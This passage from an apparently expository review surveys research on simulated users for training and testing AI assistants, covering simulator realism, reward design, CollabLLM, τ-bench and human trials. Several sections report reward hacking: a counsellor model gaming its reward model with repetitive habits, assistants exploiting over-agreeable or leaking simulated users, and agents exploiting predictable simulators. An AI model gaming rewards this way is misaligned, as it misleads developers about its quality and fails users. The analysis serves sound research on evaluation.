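| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

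The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored highest with every simulator, but its lead over the assistant trained with the basic user was within the margin of error when both were tested with the basic user.

As in the flight-booking experiment of 2005, the system trained with the crudest simulator did badly with a more lifelike one, but the failure was milder. Training with the basic user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user and by 12 with the fine-tuned one, so more than half of the improvement carried over. But people saw no improvement. The scores probably differed from people's judgments because the same two judges gave both the rewards in training and the scores in this test. An assistant that has learned what those judges like will score well with any simulated user. The cross-simulator test ranked the two assistants correctly but badly overestimated how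 much the weaker one had improved.

Suh and colleagues also examined whether the score gap between the assistants trained with the real-opening and fine-tuned users grows in longer conversations. When the real-opening simulator played the user, the gap stayed about the same from one-turn to five-turn conversations. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, and the one trained with the real-opening user dropped more. The researchers attribute its larger drop to mistakes that accumulated because its training had never included such difficult follow-up messages.

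However, this analysis compares short conversations with long ones, not early turns with late turns. The simulated user decides when to leave, so the long conversations may be those with harder requests or worse answers, and the two assistants' long conversations may have involved different requests. The human study avoids this problem because everyone continued for at least five turns. In that study, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also tended to win more often in later turns, but the uncertainty at each turn was too large to be sure of a trend.

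Suh and colleagues compared the simulators with real users on nine measures, which gives some evidence about which kinds of realism matter for training. Assistants were generally better when trained with simulators that more closely resembled people in the meaning of their messages, the spread of message lengths and when they stopped. Resemblance in average word length or capitalisation had no such relation to assistant quality. There were too few simulators to tell which of the useful measures matters most.

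### Larger simulators

A larger simulator model appeared to help only when it was fine-tuned. The table shows WildBench results for assistants trained with simulators of different sizes. The prompted simulators all used personas.

| Simulator | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Qwen2.5 14B | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Prompted, Qwen3 14B | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Prompted, Qwen3 32B | 59.2% | 63.3% |
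| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5 32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |

The effect of size differs less clearly between prompted and fine-tuned simulators than Suh and colleagues suggest. They report no significant gain from larger prompted simulators, but the assistant trained with the prompted 32B user won 53.3% of direct comparisons with the one trained with the prompted Qwen3 14B user, and the margin of error of 2.7 points just excludes a tie. Among the fine-tuned simulators, going from 7B to 14B made no significant difference, and the clear gain came from 14B to 32B. With one training run for each simulator, the evidence suggests that size helps fine-tuned simulators more, but doesn't show that it does nothing for prompted ones.

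The proposed explanation is that a larger fine-tuned model imitates people more closely, while a larger prompted model only writes more fluently. Suh and colleagues measure imitation by perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

where $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ are the words or parts of words that real users wrote. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as unsure of the next one as if it had to choose evenly among four. Perplexity fell from 4.85 to 4.22 between the 7B and 14B simulators and to 4.01 for the 32B one. Most of the improvement in imitation therefore came in the first step, while most of the improvement in the trained assistant came in the second. Either perplexity misses something important or chance affected these runs.

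Naous and colleagues had found a similar contrast when they evaluated the simulators themselves. Their 8-billion-parameter UserLM did better than the 1-billion-parameter version on all six measures of human-like behaviour, but among prompted Llama models of about the same sizes, the larger one did better on only one.

### Natural wording and keeping to the task

A simulated user has to sound like a person and also communicate what the task requires. Fine-tuning helps with the task as well in some respects. Naous and colleagues had an assistant reply that it didn't know the answer and suggest another subject. The fine-tuned UserLM stuck to its original request 95% of the time, compared with 71% for a prompted GPT-4o. When the assistant instead asked the user for the answer, UserLM avoided trying to give one in 94% of cases, compared with only 39% for GPT-4o.

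UserLM conveyed less of the required information than a prompted GPT-4o user, about 76% compared with 85%, in the coding and maths conversations where the GPT-4o assistant did worse with UserLM. It also added requirements far more often, such as insisting that a function be named "rabbit". Some of the assistant's lower success rate may therefore be due to the simulator. Naous and colleagues used UserLM only to test assistants, and Microsoft's *UserLM-8b model card* lists generating training data as a possible use that its developers had not yet tried.

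Gul and colleagues tried to get both qualities in UserLM-2.0 (October 2026). They fine-tuned a simulator on recorded conversations and then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats a message word for word or starts answering as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task's points that the simulated user conveys. Naturalness is 1 if a classifier labels the user's messages as written by a real person, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after making every point and subtracts 0.2 if the user ends it too early.

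A simulated user that sounds natural but leaves after making three of four points scores 0.75 for coverage plus 1 for sounding natural, minus 0.2 for leaving early, for a total of 1.55. One that makes every point and leaves at the right time but sounds artificial scores only 1.2, and one that does everything right scores 2.2. Gul and colleagues gave the simulator a vaguer description of the task than the one they used to score coverage, to discourage it from reciting its instructions.

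A conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the points, and at least one of three detectors classifies the user's messages as human-written. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% before reinforcement learning and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the prompted models. When the reward omitted the naturalness term, or both the coverage and termination terms, reinforcement learning reduced the number of valid conversations. The standard is imperfect, since only 80.2% of real conversations meet it, and UserLM-2.0 had an advantage because it was trained on several of the same criteria.

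The simulator that had trained Suh and colleagues' best assistant produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time. The rate was 56% when the task had one point to convey and about 1% when it had seven. This suggests a simulator can be useful for training even if it fails at much of its job. Its weakness may also have mattered less in Suh and colleagues' experiment, because every conversation there began with a real message. According to Gul and colleagues, real users convey 56% of their points in the first message on average, so the simulator had fewer points left to convey.

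A simulator that combines natural wording with complete information might train an even better assistant, but Gul and colleagues evaluated the simulated conversations, not assistants trained on them. Long tasks with many requirements would be the best test of this, because on those tasks the older fine-tuned simulator fails most often and even UserLM-2.0 produces a valid conversation only 13% of the time.

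### A simulated user that also gives the score

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user conversed and separate judges gave the reward. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, combined the two jobs. Before each new message, their simulator writes a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply, which the assistant never sees. It contains a thought, a judgment of whether the assistant followed the request, a rating from 1 to 5, a reaction (criticism, praise or neither) and, where there is criticism or praise, a few words about the reason. The simulator produces the evaluation $z$ first and then a message $u$ that fits it:

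$$P(z_{t+1}, u_{t+1} \mid c_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid c_t)\, P(u_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1}, c_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the conversation so far. In one example, the simulated user wants help with a browser extension and decides that the assistant has misunderstood the set-up. It privately rates the reply 2 but writes only "try something different". In training, the average of the ratings over the conversation is the assistant's reward.

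The WildChat recordings contain no private thoughts or ratings, so Naous, Boutilier and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation, including the user's next message, and infer what the user had probably been thinking. These are an outside reader's guesses, and in Meshi and colleagues' shopping study, outside readers were poor at judging how satisfied people had been.

The resulting ratings were still informative. On 909 conversations about maths tutoring and document writing, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with people's own ratings, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, and the difference was no longer significant. A larger model therefore improved the prompted simulator's ratings but not the fine-tuned one's, the reverse of what Suh and colleagues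 found when using simulators to train assistants.

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant in five ways, using 4-billion-parameter simulators and, for some runs, a 14-billion-parameter judge. They tested the assistants on WildBench, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. The last column gives the estimated training computation in units of $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations.

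| Simulated user | Source of reward | Requirements met | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.3 |
| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned, no evaluations | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.5 |
| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.5 |

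When the fine-tuned simulator gave the reward, computation fell by more than half and the score did not drop. Most of the saving came from removing the judge, though, and the prompted simulator produced nearly the same result with slightly less computation.

The choice of simulator made little difference here. Training with the prompted user and a judge produced 87% of the best assistant's gain. With a separate judge in both cases, training with the ordinary fine-tuned user gave a result only 0.8 points better than training with the prompted one. Suh and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter assistant scored 5.1 points higher on requirements met after training with their fine-tuned user than with the comparable prompted one, which also started from real first messages. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues call their results consistent with that study. Both studies favor the fine-tuned user, but the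 size of its advantage is very different.

One possible reason is that the training conversations were shorter, with at most three user messages instead of five. The first message was real, so the simulator wrote at most two. The simulators were also much smaller. Chance may also have contributed, because the researchers repeated the test three times for each assistant but report only one training run of each kind.

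The quality of the reward mattered far more in this experiment than the choice of simulated user. When a 3-billion-parameter judge replaced the 14-billion-parameter one, the share of requirements met fell from 39.8% to 32.5% with the prompted user and from 41.1% to 34.8% with the fine-tuned user that wrote evaluations. A developer with a weak judge would probably gain more by improving the judge than by replacing the simulated user.

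The small lead of the simulator with evaluations is also open to doubt because the same Gemini model estimated the ratings used to train the simulator and graded the assistants. Any bias in that model's ratings could have passed through the simulator into the assistant and then raised the assistant's grade. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues did not test the assistants with people, so it is unknown whether users would prefer the one trained to earn a simulated user's approval.

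## Document editing and maths tutoring with an over-agreeable simulated user

If training rewards each reply on its own, a full draft written from a vague request will usually score higher than a clarifying question, which hasn't yet produced any text for the document. This happens even when the question would have led to a better draft. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used a simulated user to continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply, then scored the result.

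### Scoring a reply by the turns that follow

The score of a reply $m$, given the conversation $h$ so far and the user's goal $g$, is

$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(h, m, f \mid g)\right],$$

where $f$ is a simulated continuation and $R$ scores the conversation as a whole. Wu and colleagues estimated the average from three continuations of at most two turns each. $R$ adds together how close the final product comes to a target, an LLM judge's rating of how engaging the assistant was, and a penalty for length. In document editing the measure of closeness was BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with the target article.

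Suppose someone asks for an article about cycling in cities. If the assistant writes a draft, three simulated continuations score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, an average of 0.3. If it asks who will read the article, they score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.5, so training makes the question more probable. (These numbers are invented.) Wu and colleagues give a real example, in which a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. A judge that saw only the replies preferred one that also removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The look-ahead score was higher for a reply that asked about such choices first.

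GPT-4o-mini played the user in these continuations. Its prompt contained the finished target document and instructions to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes. The trained assistant was Llama 3.1 8B.

In tests with the same simulated user, Wu and colleagues report 18.5% better task performance than the best untrained version, which was told to ask questions. The absolute gains are modest. BLEU rose from 35.0 to 36.8, the share of coding tasks solved from 11% to 13%, and the share of maths problems solved from 12.5% to 16.5%, or eight more problems out of 200. The interactivity rating for editing rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100, but training had rewarded the assistant for high ratings of that kind.

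The assistant trained on coding also asked for clarification more often on tasks outside its training. On questions about short stories, it did so for 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and for 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

### A trial with 201 writers

Wu and colleagues then had 201 Mechanical Turk workers write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the trained one, the untrained one, or the untrained one with instructions to ask questions. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns.

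Of the people who used the trained assistant, 56.9% gave their document a "very good" score of 9 or more out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained one. The paper's headline 17.6% rise in satisfaction appears to be this difference in percentage points. The percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, and with groups that small, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in twenty. People who used the trained assistant also spent 10.4% less time.

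The workers' comments make the result more convincing. One said the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another praised the trained one for "making you think of things you never thought of". The assistant instructed to ask questions annoyed one worker by repeating them. A worker also complained of having to give the trained assistant the same information again.

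A prompted simulated user can apparently train an assistant that people like better. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found no detectable benefit from a similar simulated user, but people in that study judged single replies instead of whole conversations.

### Better maths and worse editing

Wang and colleagues reused the editing and maths tasks from *CollabLLM* to train a different assistant, Gemma 3 4B. They rewarded it only at the end of each conversation, using BLEU for editing and, for maths, 1 if an LLM judge found the final answer correct and 0 if not. In one version of the training, the simulated user was Qwen2.5 7B with a prompt. In another, it was the same model after fine-tuning on transcripts, a step they call calibration. The lengths below are the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) the assistant wrote per conversation.

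| Training | Editing, BLEU | Editing, length | Maths, correct | Maths, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3% | 1,760 |
| On recorded conversations | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0% | 1,630 |
| With the prompted user | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3% | 1,970 |
| With the calibrated user | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5% | 1,860 |

Practice with the prompted user raised maths accuracy by seven points but lowered the editing score by six, and the assistant wrote 62% more than before when editing. With the calibrated user, the editing score recovered completely.

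In editing, the 8.5-point gap between the two simulated users is far larger than the variation between test runs, which was about one point. The calibrated user's leads over training on recordings in editing (34.6 against 33.8) and over the prompted user in maths are much less certain, because both are well within that variation. The three repeats also seem to cover only testing, so the reported margins leave out variation between training runs. In editing, calibration clearly prevented harm, but it is less clear that it improved results.

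It is also uncertain whether the maths assistant became a better tutor. Its task was to guide a confused student, but the reward depended only on the final answer. Wang and colleagues examined 29 problems that the untrained assistant got wrong and the assistant trained with the calibrated user got right. They attributed 62% of these improvements to solving the problem directly in fewer turns. This helps the assistant reach the answer, but a student may learn less from it.

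Wang and colleagues also tried the *CollabLLM* method on Gemma and found almost no benefit. The model scored 33.1 in editing, and its maths score stayed at 82.3%. But they used only the version that learns from conversations generated in advance, and Wu and colleagues had mostly got better results by generating new conversations during training.

### How approval and leaks could spoil the editing

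According to Wang and colleagues, prompted simulators approve bad work and give away the answer, and the assistant learns to exploit both. The claim about approval needs some qualification, because the assistant was rewarded for overlap with the target article, not for the simulated user's approval.

Approval can still harm training by giving the assistant no reason to revise. Suppose a person wants an introduction built around a nurse's story but asks only for "a better intro", and the assistant writes something generic. A real user would object and mention the nurse, and the next draft would come closer to the target. An over-agreeable simulated user says "Perfect, thanks!" and ends the conversation. If that happens every time, the assistant can raise its score only by making a better first guess, perhaps a longer one that covers more of what the target might contain, and it never learns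 to ask for details such as the nurse's story.

A leak, by contrast, raises the training score directly. The simulated user has the target article in its prompt. If it answers "What should the introduction cover?" by pasting the first paragraph, the assistant only has to copy it. Training will then favour questions that get such answers. After training, a user who says "a story about a nurse" gives the assistant almost nothing to copy.

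Either fault could explain the drop to 26.1, but Wang and colleagues didn't count how often their simulators approved a bad edit or quoted the target, and their example of over-agreement is hypothetical. Their experiment shows that changing the simulated user changed the result, but they only propose a reason. The extra length probably has more than one cause, because the assistant trained on recordings had no live user to please and still wrote 25% more than the untrained one.

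Simulated users may be over-agreeable partly because of their prompts. The *CollabLLM* prompt and Wang and colleagues' prompt both tell the simulated user that someone who knows little about the task might not notice incorrect statements. A model that follows instructions well could treat this as permission to leave mistakes uncorrected.

Two other papers give some support to the general account. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated customers are so polite and informative that they create an "easy mode" for agents. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), training with a more predictable simulated user produced higher rewards but a less competent agent, which comes closer to showing an agent exploiting the simulated user during training.

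"Over-agreeable" may be too simple a description. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared how people and simulators react when an assistant challenges a position they have stated. Real users' pushback changed far more than that of the main GPT simulator, which tended to restate its request. But that simulator disputed replies when the assistant's position was judged incorrect. A simulated user like this would correct a wrong sum but accept a dull paragraph, which would fit the rise in maths and the fall in editing. This is a guess, since Wang and colleagues used a different model, and three other simulators in the pushback study behaved more like people.

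### How simulator errors add up

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a simulator can mislead a developer about one particular assistant. Fix the assistant's policy $\pi$ and let it hold conversations of $H$ turns, numbered from 0 to $H-1$, with real or simulated users. Each turn earns a reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. The simulator's error at turn $i$ is

$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{u} \left|P_{\text{real}}(u \mid h, a) - P_{\text{sim}}(u \mid h, a)\right|\right],$$

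where $u$ is the user's response to the assistant's reply $a$, and the average covers the conversations $h$ and replies that occur with real users. If real users accept an edit 90% of the time and reject it otherwise, while the simulated user accepts it 95% of the time, the error is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The largest possible error is 2.

Let $D_t$ be the same kind of distance between real and simulated conversations at the start of turn $t$. Both begin in the same way, so $D_0 = 0$. During a turn, real and simulated users may respond differently to the same conversation, which adds at most $\delta_t$. The distance already present cannot grow by itself, because the same rule for responding, applied to two sets of conversations, never moves them further apart. Therefore

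$$D_{t+1} \le D_t + \delta_t, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad D_t \le \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \delta_i.$$

The reward at turn $t$ can depend on the conversation so far and on the user's next response, so its average differs by at most $R_{\max}(D_t + \delta_t)$. Adding up all the turns gives

$$\left|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right| \le R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{i=0}^{t}\delta_i = R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i,$$

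where $J$ is the average total reward. An error at turn $i$ counts at that turn and at every later one, which makes $H-i$ times in all.

With $\delta_i = 0.1$ at every turn and $R_{\max} = 1$, the limit on the gap for five turns is 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5. For ten turns it is 5.5, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the limit. If each turn's reward is between 0 and 1, these limits are 30% and 55% of the maximum total reward. At 19 turns the limit reaches 100% and no longer excludes any possible gap.

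Actual gaps should usually be much smaller. A gap would reach the limit only if every conversation that went differently also changed the reward by the maximum amount, and nothing later in the conversation could undo the difference. A simulated user who writes "thanks" where a person would write "ok" adds to $\delta$ but probably changes no reward at all. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel.

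The limit holds for a fixed policy, but training changes the policy. In the earlier booking example, $\delta$ is zero while the system asks its two questions. Once it has learned to guess, simulated travellers accept 60 percentage points more of its offers than real ones do, and $\delta$ jumps to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A developer who measured the error before training would not have seen this coming. If the gap were at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy the system could learn, the best policy for the simulator would do at most $2\varepsilon$ worse with real users than the best policy for them. But nobody can check that condition by observing only the current system.

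The result also fits the experiments less closely than Wang and colleagues imply. They gave a reward only at the end of the conversation, and in that case the same argument yields $R_{\max}\sum_i \delta_i$, or 0.5 for five turns and 1.0 for ten. The gap then grows in proportion to the conversation's length, so the experiments don't test the faster growth they emphasise. Wang and colleagues also did not estimate $\delta$ for either simulated user.

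### A larger model in place of people

The study's main weakness is the source of its calibration data. Wang and colleagues describe their method as fine-tuning the simulator on real human conversations, but the transcripts (1,860 for maths and 16,028 for editing) came from a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, playing the user. It used the same prompt as the calibrated simulator, so any stubbornness in the transcripts was a language model's imitation of a stubborn user.

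Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests and judged the maths answers. The calibrated user had therefore learned to imitate the same user that appeared in the tests, which gave the assistant trained with it an advantage over the one trained with the prompted user. No people took part at any stage.

If Qwen3-235B is treated as a stand-in for the public, the experiment still reasonably shows that an assistant does better when the simulated user it trains with resembles its later users. It can't show whether the calibrated user resembles people, or whether the editing assistant trained with the prompted user would have disappointed them. The choice of test user certainly affects the results. The untrained assistant scored 89.7% in maths with a simulated user that had direct access to the target answers, against 82.3% in the ordinary test. That difference is about as large as the gain from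 training with the prompted user.

Wang and colleagues expect a simulator fine-tuned on transcripts to perform poorly when an assistant behaves in ways absent from the transcripts. They suggest training it further against a continually retrained classifier, as Gul and colleagues later did. In that work, several badly chosen rewards for naturalness made the simulator less natural than it was without such a reward.

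### When the fault lies in the grader

An assistant can also raise its score by exploiting its grader, without any help from a simulated user. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to act as a counsellor. A reward model graded its replies, having learned to pick the better of two replies from about 30,000 comparisons based on psychologists' annotations. It picked correctly in 78% of comparisons it had not seen.

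In the main experiment, the counsellor model read a recorded conversation up to some point and wrote the next reply, with no simulated patient. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate test with a scale of 1 to 6, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

The counsellor had learned some repetitive habits. The share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. When one person said that irritation "kinda took over", the reply recapped the conversation at length, then offered a list of exercises. Other replies packed several questions into one turn. None of these habits is harmful once, but more than 90% of replies contained at least one of 20 such habits, and the average reply contained more than four.

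Baldo and colleagues then repeated the training with a simulated patient, who answered the counsellor for up to four replies. The same reward model scored each reply, and again the reward kept rising while the MindEval score rose and then fell. Because this happened with and without a simulated patient, the reward model is the likely cause, though the simulated patient may have had faults too.

In Wang and colleagues' editing experiment, by contrast, the grader stayed the same and the simulated user changed, and the score moved by 8.5 points. A bad result from a single training run can't distinguish between the two explanations, so a developer has to change one part at a time.

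The remedies differ as well, because a more lifelike patient would probably not stop a counsellor from saying "Okay" if the grader rewards it. Baldo and colleagues tried to repair the reward model with about 15,000 more comparisons aimed at the habits they had found, but the counsellor developed new habits, mostly different from the old. Correcting the reward throughout training worked better. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of replies and could add to a list any new habit that the grader seemed to reward. A judge then subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each listed habit it found. With this method, the final MindEval score was 3.80. MindEval is itself a simulation in which one language model plays the patient and judges the conversation, and the same model had also written the penalties. Two other judge models agreed that the corrected counsellor was better, but no clinician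 rated it.

Training against a grader can cause excessive agreement. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a judge with 3 billion parameters learned to write very long replies full of repetition and affirmation. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a far stronger judge not used in the training. The needless questions in *CollabLLM* might have a similar origin, since an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" got top marks on its test of interactivity. If the training judge used a similar standard, it would have encouraged the assistant to ask questions even when the request was clear.

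### Learning which questions to ask

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, designed a task in which a simulated user's approval plays no part. They split each detailed description of a photograph into at least 20 separate details and hid between one and 15 of them. A language model turned the rest into a request. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a dark pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. The eight hidden details include the black horse and buggy shown on the sign and the blue sky.

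The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks questions and then writes a full description for an image generator. If $k$ details are hidden, its reward is

$$u = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\chi_i(y),$$

where $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the final description $y$ contains hidden detail $i$ and 0 otherwise. Recovering six of the eight details about the sign would earn 0.75, however pleased or displeased the simulated user sounded.

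The simulated user could see the complete description, so it could still reveal hidden details without being asked. It was told to answer only what the assistant asked, one detail at a time. M R and colleagues checked 667 answers given to the trained assistant and found that only 1% of the hidden details in them came unprompted. However, 31% of the answers contained two or more hidden details, which was more than the instructions allowed. Most of the details came in reply to a question about a topic, such as what is on the sign, and fairly few in reply to a question about the exact detail.

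When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so training had not merely taught the assistant to guess or to pad its descriptions with likely details.

In a preregistered trial, 76 people each saw six photographs and tried to get the assistant to reproduce them, three with the trained version and three with the untrained one. They wrote their own requests and could answer up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The match with the photograph improved more with the trained assistant, and people answered 2.81 of its questions on average, compared with 4.90 for the untrained one. A round took 440 seconds instead of 534. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and the whole exchange averaged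 267 words instead of 195.

The trained assistant's advantage was much smaller with real users than with simulated ones. M R and colleagues measured how much closer the questions brought the description and the image to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. The advantage was between 0.040 and 0.195 with simulated users, depending on the comparison, and between 0.014 and 0.034 with people. People had less to gain because their requests were already detailed (the median was 74 words) and they usually stopped after a few questions. The advantage with people was still statistically significant on all four measures, and the image improved nearly twice as much as with the untrained assistant.

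Both assistants had to keep asking questions until the person stopped, so the trial tested the quality of their questions but not their decisions about whether to ask. In simulation, when the trained assistant could decide whether to keep asking, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

Training with a simulated user that had limited patience did not help either. M R and colleagues trained a second assistant with a simulated user that could stop answering at any point. This assistant recovered 65.9% of the details from impatient simulated users, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with a patient one. The simulated user's patience was drawn at random before the conversation, so the assistant's questions could not affect it. Real people answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they stopped once they had communicated what mattered to them. M R and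 colleagues suggest making simulated patience depend on how much the user still has to say.

Every participant could also see the photograph throughout, so they could look up the answer to each question. Someone who asks for help with an article may not know how to answer a question about it until they have seen a draft.

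## Customer-service agents trained and tested with simulated customers

A customer-service agent can change orders, cancel flights and issue refunds, so its mistakes leave traces outside the conversation. This makes its work easier to check than an essay. In the best-known test of service agents, a program inspects the company's records when the conversation ends. As in M R and colleagues' experiment, the simulated user's approval doesn't count.

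### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The agent has a rulebook and tools for reading and changing a database. A prompted simulator plays the customer, using a description of what the customer wants that the agent never sees.

One simulated customer, Aarav Anderson, wants to exchange the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available and doesn't like giving out personal information. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, find the order, compare the lamps and make the change. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues explain in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) that the task counts as a success only if the final database matches the one correct version and the agent's messages contain any information the task required. An agent that exchanges the lamp for the second-cheapest one fails, even if the customer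 thanks it.

An agent therefore can't benefit from a customer who accepts anything, as the system in the earlier booking example did. But a simulated customer can still make the agent's task too easy by volunteering every order number, answering every question in full and never giving up.

*J-tau* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tasks are still unsolvable or have no single fixed answer. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a newer version that adds 114 telephone-support tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through part of the repair.

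### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues paid 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. The researchers then tested the same agent with 31 simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models among them, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

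The simulated customers wrote differently too. The table compares GPT-4o's messages with people's.

| Share of customer messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

When something went wrong, people complained ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators more often politely suggested trying something else. The researchers counted such features with word lists and text patterns, so the percentages are approximate.

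They turned each comparison into a score,

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H},$$

where $M$ is the simulator's figure and $H$ is the human one. GPT-4o's politeness scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its short messages score only 7. An overall index combines these scores with measures of how well a simulator reproduces the agent's success rates and people's ratings of the agent. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

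UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, scored 62.0, well below GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer-service agent. Training a model on what people write to ChatGPT evidently isn't enough to make it simulate an airline passenger convincingly.

*MIMESIS*, by Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta, reports a wider gap, about 20 points. A GPT-5.5 agent succeeded with 82.4% to 84.4% of customers played by three frontier models, compared with 63.6% of real people. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues obtained the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of their gap comes from the better agent. The earlier study used the same agent for both groups, so its largest gap, 14 points, is the safer estimate.

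Comparisons with study participants may overstate how much easier simulated customers are than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the participant for 62.2% of the human failures and the agent for 24.5%. In the simulated conversations, they blamed the simulated customer for 40.0% of the failures and the agent for 48.9%. Some participants presumably misread their instructions or left something out. Customers with a real problem are less likely to forget what they need.

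The participants' verdicts add to the doubt about the score. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as passes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program's verdicts were therefore almost unrelated to theirs. The program can still be right, because a customer can't see the database and may be satisfied without knowing that the agent has ordered the wrong item. But training on this score alone doesn't reward an agent for being pleasant or explaining a refusal well.

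### Difficulty, dialect and age

Seshadri and colleagues asked which tasks and which customers the simulator misjudges. With GPT-4o as both agent and customer, they ran every shop task five times and chose three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. They then had people in four countries try the 18 tasks with the same agent. Their calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|,$$

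where $s_i$ is the success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations.

For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% by construction with the simulator, because errors in opposite directions cancelled. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulator had never succeeded, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

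The first of these differences is partly an effect of the method. A task that simulated customers would complete one time in five has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, and would then count as a 0% task. Even a perfect simulator would therefore appear to underestimate success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on the easiest. The result at 60% is better evidence, because chance should have moved it towards the overall average of 68%, but it moved further away. With three tasks per level, though, one unusual task could account for much of that difference.

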